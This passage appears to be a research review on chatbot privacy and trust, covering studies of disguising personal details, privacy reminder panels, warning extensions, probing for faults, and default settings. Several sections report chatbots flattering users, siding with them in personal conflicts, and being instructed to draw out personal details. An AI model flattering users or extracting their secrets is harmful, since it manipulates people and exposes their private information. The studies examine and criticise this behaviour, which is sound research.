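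In one text, the writer called turning 30 "chill" and added that "folks respected me driving them around more". The model guessed that the writer was a taxi driver. One participant changed the ending to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", but the model could still guess the job from that. ChatGPT changed the ending to "when interacting with them", which removed the clue. Both versions still revealed the writer's age, because the task was only to hide the job.

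The researchers also examined 124 rewordings to see which strategies worked:

| Strategy | Rewordings that used it | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the meaning ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

Some people combined strategies, so the middle column adds up to more than 100%. The success rates are higher than the overall 28% because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful mainly for comparing strategies. The figure for ambiguity is based on about 14 rewordings.

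The study may exaggerate how much personal information the failed rewordings revealed, because a model can guess correctly by luck. In one case, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married because people with families often are. Participants were also rewriting strangers' comments, so they had less reason to try hard than someone hiding her own diagnosis.

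Even after the researchers told them what a model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of their four texts, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Anyone who wanted to hide something would still have had to find the detail that revealed it and remove it without making their question harder to answer. For example, a taxi driver who wants advice about difficult passengers has to mention driving them, which reveals the job. The tool that rewrites messages to keep diagnoses out of ChatGPT's memory has the same problem.

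### Reminding people while they type

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a reminder on ten computer science students. In two sessions a few days apart, the students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers didn't tell the students the study was about privacy.

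In the first session, eight of the ten computer science students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. Another withheld a few details early on but then stopped withholding them, and the last barely used the chatbot. None used the privacy settings. The students probably knew more about software than most people, but they were concentrating on the task.

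In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive information. It highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. Of the nine students who tried to send substantial amounts of such information, three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. Four students also began cutting out details before pressing "send". The panel also pointed out ChatGPT's settings for training and memory, and five students used at least one of them.

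The students changed what they did as well as what they thought. But the panel both reminded them of the risk and made it easy to act, and the study can't separate these effects. One student said he wouldn't normally disguise such details but did so because it took only a click. Every student had the panel in the second session, so practice with the tasks may also have contributed.

Students rarely protected details that the panel missed. The researchers had deliberately made it ignore some details, such as bank account numbers. Four students noticed such details or suspected that the panel might have missed something, but did nothing. Only one looked for them and removed them.

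More information sometimes made students less careful. One student planned to opt out of training but decided to leave it on after reading the description of the setting. Another opted out, turned off memory and then stopped disguising details because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them. An opt-out doesn't stop a company from storing a chat, so he may have overestimated how much the setting protected him.

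*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes what students remembered after using a simulated chatbot with privacy tools. Two students mentioned opting out of training beforehand, but only one did afterwards. Two mentioned turning off memory afterwards, up from none. It's hard to conclude much from such small numbers, but they give little reason to think the tools taught students about these controls.

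Reminders can also point out problems in a chatbot's replies. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users a browser extension that used a second model to check each reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. The extension checked replies silently for a week, then showed its warnings in the second week. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how participants used chatbots.

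People may have had good reason to ignore some of the warnings. The extension flagged more than 40% of replies, mostly for minor problems. In an earlier test, it agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on whether a conversation contained any problem, slightly more often than an independent person did (71%). So users got many warnings about things that reasonable people disagree on. To get this protection, they also had to share their chats with a second company, whose model the extension used by default.

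### Looking for faults and trusting more

Looking for a chatbot's faults can raise people's trust in it instead of making them more wary. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies from a chatbot and flag any they found. Over 551 conversations, people often failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose, whether or not they had found anything.

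Testing something can justify trusting it more, but only if the test would probably have revealed a fault. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people often looked for obvious failures, such as political favouritism or help with a crime, and could miss subtler biases. They also took a professional tone, quick answers and citations as signs of reliability. If the woman asks her chatbot for something illegal and it refuses, she learns very little about whether it will flatter her when she asks about her job.

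Ratings also rose among people who had found problems, so searching for them may not have been the cause. Spending time with a helpful chatbot might be enough to make people like it more. The ratings measure opinion, and don't show that these people would follow more of its advice or tell it more about themselves.

Conversely, people may trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

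Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But they had no clear effect on how sure people were that they had been in the right, or on whether they intended to make amends. People who saw the shorter warning rated themselves 0.08 standard deviations less in the right than people who saw no label. The margin of error ran from a drop of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The researchers had decided beforehand that a change of 0.15 would matter, so the shorter warning may have had a small but useful effect. For the stronger warning, they could rule out a useful increase in people's willingness to make amends.

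These were only intentions, and the researchers did not check who later apologised. Still, the result contrasts with the political experiments, in which some warnings substantially weakened a chatbot's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings of being understood, which their labels did not change. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but not believe it is happening to them. Someone whose chatbot agrees that her sister was unreasonable may not want to find holes in its arguments, whereas a voter who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can look for them.

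### Education or different defaults?

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the usual argument for education, that people who understand what a chatbot can and can't do are better able to decide when to rely on it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

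Education is most promising when people have a real choice but misunderstand it. A two-sentence explanation could help someone who rejects local processing because she doesn't know what it means. It would help less for people who already understand the risks but can't afford a therapist.

The other approach is to change the default, which is the setting that applies until a user changes it. If a company trains on chats by default, it can use them even if users have never heard of the setting. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023, 14 didn't know that they could opt out of training. To opt out through the setting, users also had to give up their chat history. They could keep it by filling in a form instead, but the form was linked from a help article.

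If companies trained only on the chats of people who had agreed to it, users wouldn't need to understand training to avoid it. Shorter retention would also protect users regardless of what they know, because thieves can't steal chats that the company has already erased. The best argument for changing defaults and retention is that these protections don't depend on people's beliefs or their ability to disguise details such as an epilepsy diagnosis, both of which have proved hard to change.

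The low opt-out rate in Malki and colleagues' survey doesn't show that users want a different default, since many would probably leave a different default unchanged too. Most respondents weren't very concerned about training, and companies may use the data to improve their products. Feeling safer could lead people to reveal more, as it did with the student who stopped disguising details after opting out. Revealing more would be harmful only if he had overestimated the protection.

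The operator has to change how a chatbot behaves to stop it from flattering users or drawing out their secrets, because no privacy setting will do so. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people revealed more to chatbots instructed to collect personal details, even though privacy attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups. A rule against such instructions would address the cause, whereas teaching users would work only if each of them recognised the questions and refused to answer.

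Vecchione and colleagues propose barring companies from using sensitive emotional data for advertising or training unless users have agreed beforehand and can later withdraw consent. They also want chatbots to offer better stopping points and flatter people less. Their interviews are good evidence that users want some of these changes, but the researchers didn't test whether the changes would work.

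Some protections also conflict with each other. The same researchers want companies to preserve certain records so that investigators can find out how a chatbot harmed someone, which means keeping some intimate conversations for longer. They suggest strictly limiting who can see these records, but a company can still lose or misuse anything it keeps.

For protecting stored data, the case for defaults and retention limits is stronger than the case for informing users, because these measures work even for people who never open the settings. They do less for someone deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice. If the operator erased deleted chats immediately and kept training on chats off by default, the woman with epilepsy would be safer even if she had never read a help page. She would still have to judge whether the chatbot was right to agree that her employer didn't need to know.
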